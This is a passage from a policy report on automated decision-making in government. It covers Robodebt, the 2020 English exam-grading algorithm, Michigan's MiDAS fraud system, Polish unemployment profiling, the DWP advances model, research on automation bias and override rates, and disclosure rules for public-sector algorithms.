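The people Withnell spoke to may not have believed him for long. The NACC found that several Social Services officials knew by 25 March 2015 that the proposal still involved averaging, though the Royal Commission had found no basis for concluding that one of them, Paul McBride, knew this. The NACC also found that these officials had come to accept or tolerate Human Services' view of the law. Wilson was more clearly deceived at the time, but the NACC did not accept that she remained deceived until January 2017. In late 2015 a colleague had raised concerns with her and asked whether to warn the minister, and she replied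 that they should not, because "the Government wants to do it".

The NACC rejected part of the Royal Commission's case against Wilson. It saw nothing dishonest in her failure to mention the 2014 advice on 16 January 2017, because that meeting was only to plan the investigation. It was also not satisfied that she had deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which might have shown that the scheme had hardly changed. The department's own lawyers had not thought to send them. The NACC would have been inclined to accept her innocent explanation for leaving out the 2014 advice on 23 February, since two colleagues had at first read the Ombudsman's request as narrowly as she claimed she had. But she had approved the false account of the scheme's history given on 1 March, knowing it was misleading, and this made the earlier omission look deliberate.

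The Royal Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. It also found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the NACC's report clears him of misleading Cabinet and shows that his evidence about averaging was not untrue. The NACC did clear him of corrupt conduct and accepted his denial that he had wanted officials to avoid legislation. Averaging had also existed for decades in a limited form. But these points do not make the proposal he took to Cabinet less misleading.

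The NACC considered the conduct of Withnell and Wilson serious but referred nobody for prosecution. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors could not use the answers the NACC had compelled them to give, even though those answers had helped to establish who misled whom. Without Withnell's admissions, for example, there would be reasonable doubt about how far he was involved and what he believed.

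## The 2020 exam grades in England: a statistical model described as human judgement

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, published the method it used for the 2020 grades, including a formula and a worked example, whereas the officials behind Robodebt had kept its method out of the papers they sent to Cabinet. But in the week of publication, the ICO, the data protection regulator, reported Ofqual's assurance that the method involved no automated decision-making. Later that month the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, made the opposite error by blaming a "mutant algorithm".

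### What teachers sent in

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid-19. They included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which most university offers depend on. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that Ofqual had advised holding socially distanced exams as the first choice, delaying them as the second and calculating grades as the third (Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020).

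Ofqual asked teachers to give each pupil the grade they would most likely have got in the exam, and to rank the pupils within each grade. Schools and colleges sent in more than 5 million of these judgements in early June.

The teachers' grades were generous. If they had stood, the share of A levels graded A* would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year, and the share graded B or above from 51.1% to 65%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. That may be reasonable for any one pupil, but some pupils always have a bad day, so grades predicted this way are too high overall. Some schools were also more generous than others. Ofqual therefore had the exam boards run every school's results through a statistical model,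 a step it called standardisation. Ofqual still relied on teachers to rank their pupils, because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

### From a school's past results to one pupil's grade

The model first predicted what share of a school's pupils would get each grade in a subject. It started from the school's own recent results, which for most A levels meant 2017 to 2019. It then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at about 16. For one grade at one school, the formula was:

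P = c + r(q − p)

Ofqual's example is a school with 35 pupils taking an A-level subject in 2020. These are its figures for grade B.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Share of the school's past pupils who got a B or better | 42.7% |
| p | Share of those past pupils who would have done so if the school had matched the national pattern | 38.3% |
| q | Share of this year's pupils who would do so if the school matched the national pattern | 43.7% |
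| r | Share of pupils with usable GCSE records, this year or in the past, whichever is lower | 0.89 |
| P | Predicted share of this year's pupils with a B or better | 47.5% |

Ofqual derived the national pattern from past results. It sorted earlier pupils into ten bands by average GCSE score and calculated the percentage of each band that had got each A-level grade. In its example, 94.5% of the top band had a B or better, compared with 4.1% of the bottom band. The model applied these percentages to the number of pupils a school had in each band, then added the bands together.

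At this school, 42.7% of past pupils had got a B or better, compared with the 38.3% expected from their GCSE results under the national pattern. The formula preserved that advantage because it added only the change in expectations between past and present pupils. The 2020 pupils had stronger GCSEs, which raised the expected share by 5.4 percentage points. Some of them had no usable GCSE record, so the model added only 89% of that rise, or 4.8 points, and predicted that 47.5% would get a B or better.

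The model calculated 47.5% of 35 pupils as 16.6 and rounded it to 17, the number who could get a B or better. By the same method, it allowed 8 pupils an A or A* and 28 a C or better. It then applied these numbers to the teachers' ranking, so the pupils ranked 9th to 17th provisionally got a B and those ranked 18th to 28th a C.

Suppose a pupil called Priya was 18th on the list. Her teachers had given her a B, but the model provisionally gave her a C.

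One more step could still change Priya's grade. The model placed every pupil on a scale with 100 marks for each grade, on which a B started at 400. Priya was at the top of the Cs in her school, so the formula gave her 392, while the pupil ranked 17th got 401. These marks came from the ranking and the predicted grade shares, not from an assessment of anyone's work. The exam boards then moved the grade boundaries until the national results were close to a national prediction. If the boundary for a B fell from 400 to 390, for example, Priya would get a B instead of a C.

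### When the teacher's grade counted

This calculation does not use the B that Priya's teachers gave her. The exam boards used teachers' grades to join the separate rankings into one list, with everyone predicted an A above everyone predicted a B. After that, in a class of this size, the grades had no effect on the result. If her teachers had predicted an A for all 35 pupils and kept them in the same order, Priya would still have got a C.

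Her teachers' ranking affected who received the last B, but not how many Bs there were. If they had put her 17th, she would have got the B, and the pupil she displaced would have got the C.

Small classes were an exception, because a handful of past results cannot support a reliable prediction. Ofqual measured size with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the smaller number, of this year's entry and the school's total entry in the past years. A class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils in the subject counted as 12:

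1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.5/24) = 12

Priya's class counted as about 51 pupils. Above 15, the model alone determined how many pupils got each grade. Below 15, Ofqual combined the model's prediction with the teachers' grades, giving the teachers' grades more weight as the group got smaller. In the smallest groups, and in schools with no past results in the subject, pupils got the grades their teachers had given them. In the 2019 data, 18.5% of A-level entries came from groups that counted as 15 or fewer.

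Ofqual expected this exception to allow some generous grades. It could have lowered grades in larger classes to keep the national total steady, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in those classes.

Schools could easily have overestimated how much their teachers' grades counted. A process chart on one school's website, Alec Reed Academy's *Process for awarding GCSEs, AS and A levels summer 2020* (2020), shows exam boards lowering generous grades and raising severe ones. This suggests the boards started from the teacher's grade and corrected it, when in a class like Priya's they replaced it. Ofqual was more open with technical readers, telling them that "the disassociation from CAGs" (the teachers' grades) kept schools from gaining or losing by how generously they had graded.

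### What Ofqual told the data protection regulator

Ofqual's *Privacy notice* (2020), updated in May, told pupils that the regulator was developing "approaches" to awarding grades. It did not mention a model or automated processing, perhaps because Ofqual was still working on the design.

In a much fuller privacy impact statement published before results day, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged that the process had "automated elements as well as human elements" and explained that the model would allocate grades to pupils. But it argued that a grade was "not based solely on automated processing", which would put grades outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

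By 14 August, the day after pupils got their A-level results, the ICO had issued a statement. According to Computer Weekly, the ICO said Ofqual had stated that automated decision-making "does not take place when the standardisation model is ...", because teachers and exam board officers were involved. That same day, a data protection blogger pointed out in *A-levels and data protection* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2020) that this conflicted with the privacy impact statement.

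In its own document, Ofqual claimed only that the decisions were not "solely" automated, and a decision can be partly automated without falling under Article 22. The ICO's account omitted "solely" and said that no automated decision-making had taken place. Since that wording is the ICO's, the qualification may have been dropped when Ofqual's position was passed to the ICO.

The published claim was false as a description of how pupils got their grades. Software determined that Priya's class would have 17 grades of B or better and converted her rank of 18th into a C, without anyone looking at her work and deciding that it deserved that grade.

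Ofqual's narrower legal claim was more reasonable. Teachers who knew Priya had ranked her, other staff at her school had signed off the ranking, and the model could not change the order. Responsible officers at the exam boards then reviewed the results for each subject, investigated anomalies, sometimes at individual schools, and could refuse to approve the awards. Robodebt's software sent out debts in 2016 with much less human involvement. For pupils in the smallest classes, Ofqual was clearly right, because a teacher had chosen the grade they received.

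The claim is weak for Priya. Her teachers had finished their part before the model ran. They didn't know where the line between B and C would fall, and they couldn't move her across it once they found out. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance, which organisations did not have in 2020, does not count entering data as meaningful involvement. The exam board officers had real authority, but they mainly used it to check that the model was working as designed. They could confirm that the right number of pupils got a B without considering whether Priya should be one of them.

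Taylor's evidence to the Education Committee also counts against Ofqual. In June, Ofqual had looked for a way to protect unusually able pupils at schools with weak past results, but its lawyers advised that extra rules for them would involve arbitrary judgements it could not justify. Taylor told MPs that a valid decision about one of these pupils "would require a degree of human judgment and therefore a form of appeal". This implies that the pupil got the grade before that judgement was made.

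A pupil who thought that standardisation had produced the wrong grade had to ask the school to appeal. Only pupils alleging bias or discrimination could act for themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Potential data protection challenges to A level results* suggested that, if the grades were solely automated decisions, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 might have let a pupil demand that a person reconsider the grade. Pupils who believed the ICO's statement had no reason to make that demand. It is unclear how much a reconsideration would have achieved, since there was no exam script to mark again.

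The ICO passed Ofqual's claim on to the public without endorsing it, and with no visible sign of having tested it. It told people to take their concerns to the exam boards first. Information Rights and Wrongs objected that the GDPR obliges the ICO to handle complaints and doesn't require people to complain elsewhere first. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons found it unclear why Ofqual had taken that view. After the government abandoned the grades, the ICO said its enquiries were "ongoing", GRC World Forums reported. It does not appear to have published a decision on whether Article 22 applied.

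Whoever briefed the ICO may have been using careless legal shorthand rather than lying. But Ofqual's technical staff knew how the model worked, and their report was public by the time the ICO issued its statement.

Ofqual also limited what it disclosed about the method. In July the Education Committee had asked it to publish the model in good time for others to examine. Ofqual released an outline but held back the algebra and the definition of a small class until results day. Taylor explained that schools could otherwise have worked out some pupils' grades early, which was a real risk because each school already had its own ranking and past results. The delay also meant that outsiders first saw the full formula on the day it took effect. Ofqual later published computer code for the calculation, according to Education Business' *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published*.

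A statistician could use these documents to reproduce Priya's C, but not to determine whether a teacher's ranking made the grade a human decision. That is a question of law, and the public had only Ofqual's answer to it.

### Results day and the reversal

The BBC reported that nearly 40% of the A-level grades issued on 13 August were lower than teachers' assessments. The national share of grades at A or above still rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Priya's result counts as a success by that measure, though getting a C instead of a B can lose someone a university place.

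Able pupils at schools with poor past results were most at risk. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years, the formula started from zero A*s, and a single outstanding pupil could do little to change that. Ofqual counted about 0.2% of results as potentially anomalous in this way, but that figure covers only the cases that stood out. Taylor estimated that roughly a third of pupils would get a grade one higher or lower than they would have earned in an exam, and nobody could tell which pupils. Even the accuracy figures behind such estimates were calculated as if teachers had ranked everyone correctly.

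The exception for small classes favoured private schools, which had more of them, and large sixth-form and further education colleges did worse. Taylor accepted both points in front of the Education Committee, but argued that private schools would have had an even bigger advantage if the teachers' grades had stood. That is a reason to standardise grades, but it does not make the exception fair to a college with 200 pupils in a subject.

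The evidence on poorer pupils is mixed. The education department confirmed that at grades C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and calculated ones was 10.42% for lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for higher ones. At A and A*, the gap was larger for higher groups, according to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020). Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's head of research, told the committee that final results for each group had changed about as little as in a normal year. This is good evidence that the model did not create new inequalities. But the model was built to reproduce the results that exams would have given, including any gaps that unequal schooling had already caused.

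After Scotland abandoned its moderated grades, but before results day in England, Williamson announced that pupils in England could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual had warned him that it could not be confident this would work, because few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. Ofqual published criteria for these appeals at about 3 p.m. on Saturday 15 August, having agreed them with the department and, as Taylor understood it, with Williamson's office. That evening Williamson phoned to say the criteria were not government policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m. and took them down.

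By then, Taylor said, the board expected that mock appeals would give 85% to 90% of pupils their teachers' grades anyway, and might leave a few pupils at a disadvantage. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades for everyone. The government announced the change on 17 August, and Priya got her B. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher kept it, according to an ICO decision notice.

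Lawyers had been preparing court challenges to the grades, according to Information Rights and Wrongs. The reversal came before any judge ruled on whether teachers and exam board officers had really made the decisions.

When Ofqual appeared before the committee on 2 September, the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, summed up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor apologised to pupils and accepted a share of the responsibility, but denied that a better algorithm would have solved the problem. He said the mistake was to believe that the public would ever accept calculated grades. He had an interest in saying so, because Ofqual designed the algorithm and ministers chose to calculate grades. Scotland's experience partly supports him, because its approach gave more weight to teachers' grades and the public still rejected the results.

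### The "mutant algorithm"

FE Week's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* recalls that Johnson used the phrase "mutant algorithm" when speaking to pupils that summer. The phrase implied that the algorithm had changed from what it was supposed to be. When an MP asked at what point it had mutated, Meadows replied that she did not believe it ever had.

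She was right. The model followed a fixed procedure that people had designed, and Ofqual had tested 11 or 12 alternatives before choosing it. It lowered grades because ministers wanted the 2020 results to look like those of other years. Williamson told Parliament in March that the distribution of grades would follow a similar pattern to that of other years. He then issued a formal direction to Ofqual. The law requires the regulator to take account of government policy set out in such a direction, as Ofqual (2025) explained in a statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

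Ministers also knew the risks. On 16 March, two days before Williamson cancelled the exams, Ofqual advised that moderating teachers' estimates fairly for all pupils would be challenging, if not impossible. Its officials then met the schools minister every week. On 7 August they briefed Downing Street on the risks to able pupils in weaker schools and to schools that had expected to improve.

Five years later, at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Johnson was still blaming the algorithm. He called it a disaster, and the Inquiry's barrister, Clair Dobbin, replied, "You keep saying the algorithm". She put it to him that its whole purpose was to mark grades down if teachers had set them too high. Johnson accepted that the aim had been to prevent grade inflation and took responsibility for choosing "the wrong initial model". His complaint that the model gave many pupils the wrong grades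 was fair, but the model had not malfunctioned, and Ofqual had warned about this failure.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this kind of evasion "agency laundering". In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), they describe how people with power over an outcome obscure who is responsible for it by handing the task to a process and crediting that process with qualities such as neutrality or accuracy. The process is often software, but it could also be a committee.

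Johnson's remark fits most of this description. Ministers had the power and delegated the task, and by calling the algorithm "mutant" he implied that it had departed from their instructions. The remark fits less well in that agency launderers usually praise the process so that others will accept its results, whereas Johnson disowned it after the results had failed. Ministers had defended the grades for several days before that, which is closer to the usual pattern. But there is no sign that they chose a statistical model to hide behind it. Williamson had stated the aim in Parliament, so anyone who doubted Johnson's account could trace the policy to Williamson.

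Ministers did not bear all the responsibility either. Ofqual could lawfully have refused a direction that contradicted its statutory duties, and it chose the details, including the treatment of small classes. Sir Jon Coles, a former senior education official who ran a group of schools, had warned Ofqual about the model's fairness. The education department sat on the board that oversaw the work, alongside Ofqual and the exam boards. A Cabinet Office note of 24 August 2020, read out at the Inquiry, also criticised the policy. The note called it striking that nobody had tested early on what the department was trying to achieve, such as whether preventing grade inflation should come first.

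The statistics watchdog later found that the teams who built the models in all four UK nations had "worked with integrity", FE Week reported. By then Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, had resigned, and the education department's most senior official had left. Williamson had stayed on as education secretary after the reversal.

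## Evidence on the claim that a human makes the final decision

Officials often answer questions about an automated system by saying that a human makes the final decision. Ofqual made a similar argument about the 2020 grades, pointing to the teachers and exam board officers involved. The claim is reassuring only if the human can change the result and has a fair chance of noticing when it is wrong.

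Michigan's unemployment agency allows a rare comparison, because between 2013 and 2015 it accused some people of fraud after an investigator had worked on their case and others without anyone looking at theirs.

### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, searched unemployment records for signs of dishonest benefit claims. It could then charge someone with fraud and demand money without any employee's involvement. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that Michigan's unemployment agency billed people for the benefits in question plus a 400% fine and interest.

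Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two databases can't show. Claimants alleged in later lawsuits that MiDAS sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing records. In some cases, the employer had reported only a total for the quarter, and the agency assumed that the person had earned wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt involved much the same mistake with annual income.

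The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program had raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |

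Investigators probably prevented many false accusations, but the table can't show how many, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and may have sent them the stronger ones. An official could truthfully have told these 22,589 claimants that a person had worked on their case, yet the agency later withdrew nearly half of the accusations.

In most of the reversed cases, people had not meant to cheat but had received benefits they weren't entitled to, so they could still owe money. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases in that review. The 85% figure is a better guide to the fully automated findings because it covers all of those that nobody appealed. Claimants eventually won a $20 million settlement,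 according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Poland: clerks who changed one result in 170

Polish job centres involved a person in every case. From 2014 to 2019, clerks gave unemployed people a computer-based interview, and an algorithm used the answers to assign each of them to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had to fit what people told them into fixed lists of answers. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The algorithm put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, which was for those it rated furthest from work.

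Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

The clerks may have left the computer's results alone because they trusted it, but they also had practical reasons. HIIG described rules that made it difficult to change someone's category. Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system for Panoptykon, mentioned lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors, as well as belief in the algorithm's objectivity. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, so they could not make clerks reconsider the results either.

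Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations of the people overseeing such systems. Her study of the Polish case finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all affect whether frontline staff can oversee an algorithm. So training clerks to be more sceptical would do little good if their managers treated every change they made to the algorithm's results as a problem.

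Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018 because the government had used a regulation to specify what data to collect, and the constitution required a statute. The government abolished profiling the following year.

### How to read an override rate

The Polish figure of 0.58% is an override rate, the share of a system's results that human reviewers change. A rate near zero may mean that the system is almost always right, or that the reviewers can't or won't correct it. To tell which, someone also has to find out how often the system is wrong, for example by re-examining a random sample of cases.

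Suppose that four offices each handle 1,000 cases, and that every result is either right or wrong.

| | Good system, careful staff | Bad system, powerless staff | Bad system, careful staff | Good system, careless staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 10 | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Results that staff changed | 10 | 10 | 190 | 190 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| Errors that staff corrected | 9 | 9 | 180 | 5 |
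| Correct results that staff made wrong | 1 | 1 | 10 | 185 |
| Errors left after review | 2 | 192 | 30 | 190 |

The number of wrong decisions sent out is the system's errors, minus those that staff corrected, plus those that staff introduced. A low override rate does not show whether this number is small. Two of the offices have an override rate of 1%, but one sends out 2 wrong decisions and the other 192. A high rate does not show it either, because staff who change 190 results may be correcting a bad system's errors or introducing errors into a good system's results.

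Polish clerks changed only about six profiles in every 1,000, and there is good evidence that this was not because the algorithm was almost always right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the algorithm, but it is hard to believe that such a system was right more than 99% of the time. If it put even 100 people in every 1,000 in the wrong profile, the clerks would have corrected at most about six of those errors.

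Override rates also cover only the cases that reach a reviewer, so they don't measure mistakes in cases the system settles alone. They miss informal corrections too. A Polish clerk who thought someone needed training could have picked answers that led to the right profile, leaving nothing to override. And a zero rate is meaningless when the rules forbid changes, as they did after Australia removed assessors' power to override its aged care algorithm.

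### Britain: who decides on a benefit advance

Britain's welfare department, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), has repeatedly claimed that humans make its decisions. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. Since May 2022 a machine learning model has scored these requests for the risk of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, DWP holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A DWP spokesperson told the journalist Sam Trendall that "real people always make the final call" (*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026).

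The claim that a human makes the final decision is true of refusals. DWP's model cannot refuse a request, and a caseworker can approve one that it has flagged. DWP has also taken a sensible precaution against caseworkers deferring to the model. It does not show them the risk score, and it mixes the model's referrals with a control group that includes requests rated as low risk, so caseworkers do not know whether the model sent them a case.

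A human does not make the final decision in every case. DWP's public transparency record for its model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that "All payment decisions are made by a human", but it also compares the delay for flagged requests with the delay for requests "that are approved automatically". The two statements cannot both be right. DWP may have been thinking only of refusals, since an automatic approval does no harm to an honest applicant. But the model, not a caseworker, also determines whose payment stops and who has to find more evidence.

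The harm from a referral is usually modest. In the year to March 2025, the median flagged request that a caseworker approved was paid one day later than an unflagged one. But some delays may have been longer, and people ask for an advance because they are short of money.

The burden also falls unevenly across groups. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how likely the model was to flag people in different groups and how likely caseworkers were to refuse their flagged requests.

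| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a referral | Likelihood of refusal after a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

The figures for older applicants are evidence that the human review is real. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 much more often than those aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers were much less likely to agree with its flags for the older group. If staff had approved whatever the computer suggested, they would have agreed equally often for both groups. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for these groups and promised to retrain it.

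Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as referrals of UK nationals, but there were many more of them. Suppose the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and caseworkers refuse half of those flagged. The other five applicants are genuine but have to wait. Among 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals, the model would flag about 23, and at the same refusal rate about 12 genuine applicants would have to wait. Even if caseworkers decide every case correctly, they can't undo the extra demands for evidence.

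The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) was more reassuring. The IMA, which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, saw confidential data showing that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and took no further action. That rules out the kind of indicator the Dutch tax authority used but does not explain the difference in referrals, which could arise if other details the model uses are more common among foreign applicants.

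DWP's measure of accuracy is also circular, because it counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance. Wrongly refusing a genuine applicant therefore counts as a success for the model, and DWP uses review outcomes to train the model further. DWP would need an independent check of some refusals to avoid this circularity.

Outsiders cannot calculate how often caseworkers overrule this model, because DWP withholds the scale of its use, saying the information could help fraudsters. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, saving less than £5 million (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If the model had flagged 10,000 requests, caseworkers would have overruled it 30% of the time; at 70,000, the rate would have been 90%, and 63,000 people would have faced a needless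 check.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and how many of those referrals staff had upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to send claims "directly for fraud investigation". It gave figures for savings, extra staff and the overall level of benefit fraud, but none of the figures Spencer had asked for.

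The answer may be literally accurate, because a caseworker's review of an advance is not a formal fraud investigation. But it used the present tense, although Spencer had asked about the years since 2023, and it did not mention the advances model. An MP unaware of that model would have concluded that there was nothing to count. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model, to choose existing claims for review. DWP again said that staff would make all decisions.

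### Do people defer to the computer?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other information shows that it is wrong. People may act on a bad recommendation, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3%.

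Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public decisions in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

In the second study, with 904 members of the public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found what they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, regardless of where the advice came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made the civil servants wary of discrimination.

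These results come from comparing a computer with a human expert. People may defer too much to both, so the results do not show that officials catch a computer's mistakes.

In a more discouraging experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. They were not welfare officials and had less at stake than in their real jobs, but they are a closer match for a benefits caseworker than students in a flight simulator are.

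Selective adherence is in some ways the harder problem because it is less visible. An agency might notice that its staff agree with the computer 99% of the time. But if staff overrule the computer for applicants they sympathise with and accept it when it flags anyone else, their override rate could look healthy even as they make the outcomes less fair.

### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

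In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that governments have relied on it without evidence that it works, and that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm too unreliable to act alone by promising that someone will check it. He also argues that the agency and its supplier can then shift responsibility for errors onto that person.

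The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to a system is blamed for its failure, although they had little control over it. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Sub-postmasters fit the description closely, since they had to answer for Horizon's figures and could not see how it had produced them. DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard", but a caseworker who wrongly refuses an advance could end up in a similar position, because they do not know why the case was sent to them.

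Green's claim about what people can do is too strong as a general rule. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the scores that staff should have seen, and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This was so even though staff didn't know about the fault, and even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the system. A later study of the same office, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), estimated that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone, and that staff reduced it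 to 9%.

Unlike the Polish clerks, these staff had information they could use to question the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Deciding which calls to investigate was also their profession, even before the algorithm was introduced. Neither study was a controlled experiment, but both examined real decisions about children, which gives them considerable weight compared with laboratory results.

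This evidence is more consistent with Green's proposed remedy than with his diagnosis. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that its particular form of oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review. Allegheny County could have offered the study of its faulty scores as such evidence. DWP could publish the number of requests its model flags, and have a second caseworker re-examine a sample of refusals and approvals without knowing the first decision.

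## The disclosure rules governments have adopted since 2019

Few governments require their agencies to publish evidence of that kind, and most do not even require them to disclose which AI systems they use. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found such a disclosure requirement in only 18% of countries, the lowest result for any of its indicators. The main rules differ in who receives the information and how much it reveals about the part humans play in decisions.

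| Rule | Who is told | When | What they learn about the degree of automation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive, 2019 | The affected person and the public | Before the decision, and again with some refusals | That a system makes the decision wholly or partly | Sanctions within government |
| UK transparency standard, compulsory for departments since 2024 | The public | Once a tool is in use | How staff use the tool and review its results | None stated |
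| Dutch algorithm register, 2022 | The public | Once a system is in use | How staff check the results | None for a missing entry |
| US AI inventories, 2020 | The public | Every year | Whether AI is the main basis for important decisions | None for a missing entry |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Regulators, the public and the affected person | Before use, during use and on request | What role the AI system played | Fines, if the member state allows them for public bodies |
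| GDPR and its UK successor | The affected person | When an organisation uses their data, and on request | That a decision was solely automated, and how the system reached it | Fines, though EU states can spare public bodies |
| Australia's Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | The public | In the privacy policy | Which decisions a program makes alone and which it helps with | Enforcement by the privacy regulator |

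None of these rules sets out what a prosecutor must tell a criminal court about a computer record. Criminal courts in England still presume that computers are reliable.

### Canada: notice even when an officer decides

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to announce, before it decides a case, that an automated system will make the decision "in whole or in part". The duty applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The Canadian government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a system as covered even if it only gives the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. If Anna's council were a Canadian federal department, it would have to notify her despite Tom's signature, because Tom worked from a machine-written summary.

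She would still learn little about his role, because "in part" is accurate whether he spent forty seconds or a whole afternoon on her claim.

The directive's other duties depend on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that the department completes and publishes before it puts a system into use. The result places the system at one of four levels, according to how serious and reversible its effects are. At Level I, the department need not notify people in advance. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without a human, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. At these two higher levels, the department must also publish a plain description of the system and include an explanation with any decision that refuses someone a benefit.

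Under the Treasury Board's method, the level depends on an impact score. A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, and up to 75% Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, such as testing and consultation, has its impact score reduced by 15%.

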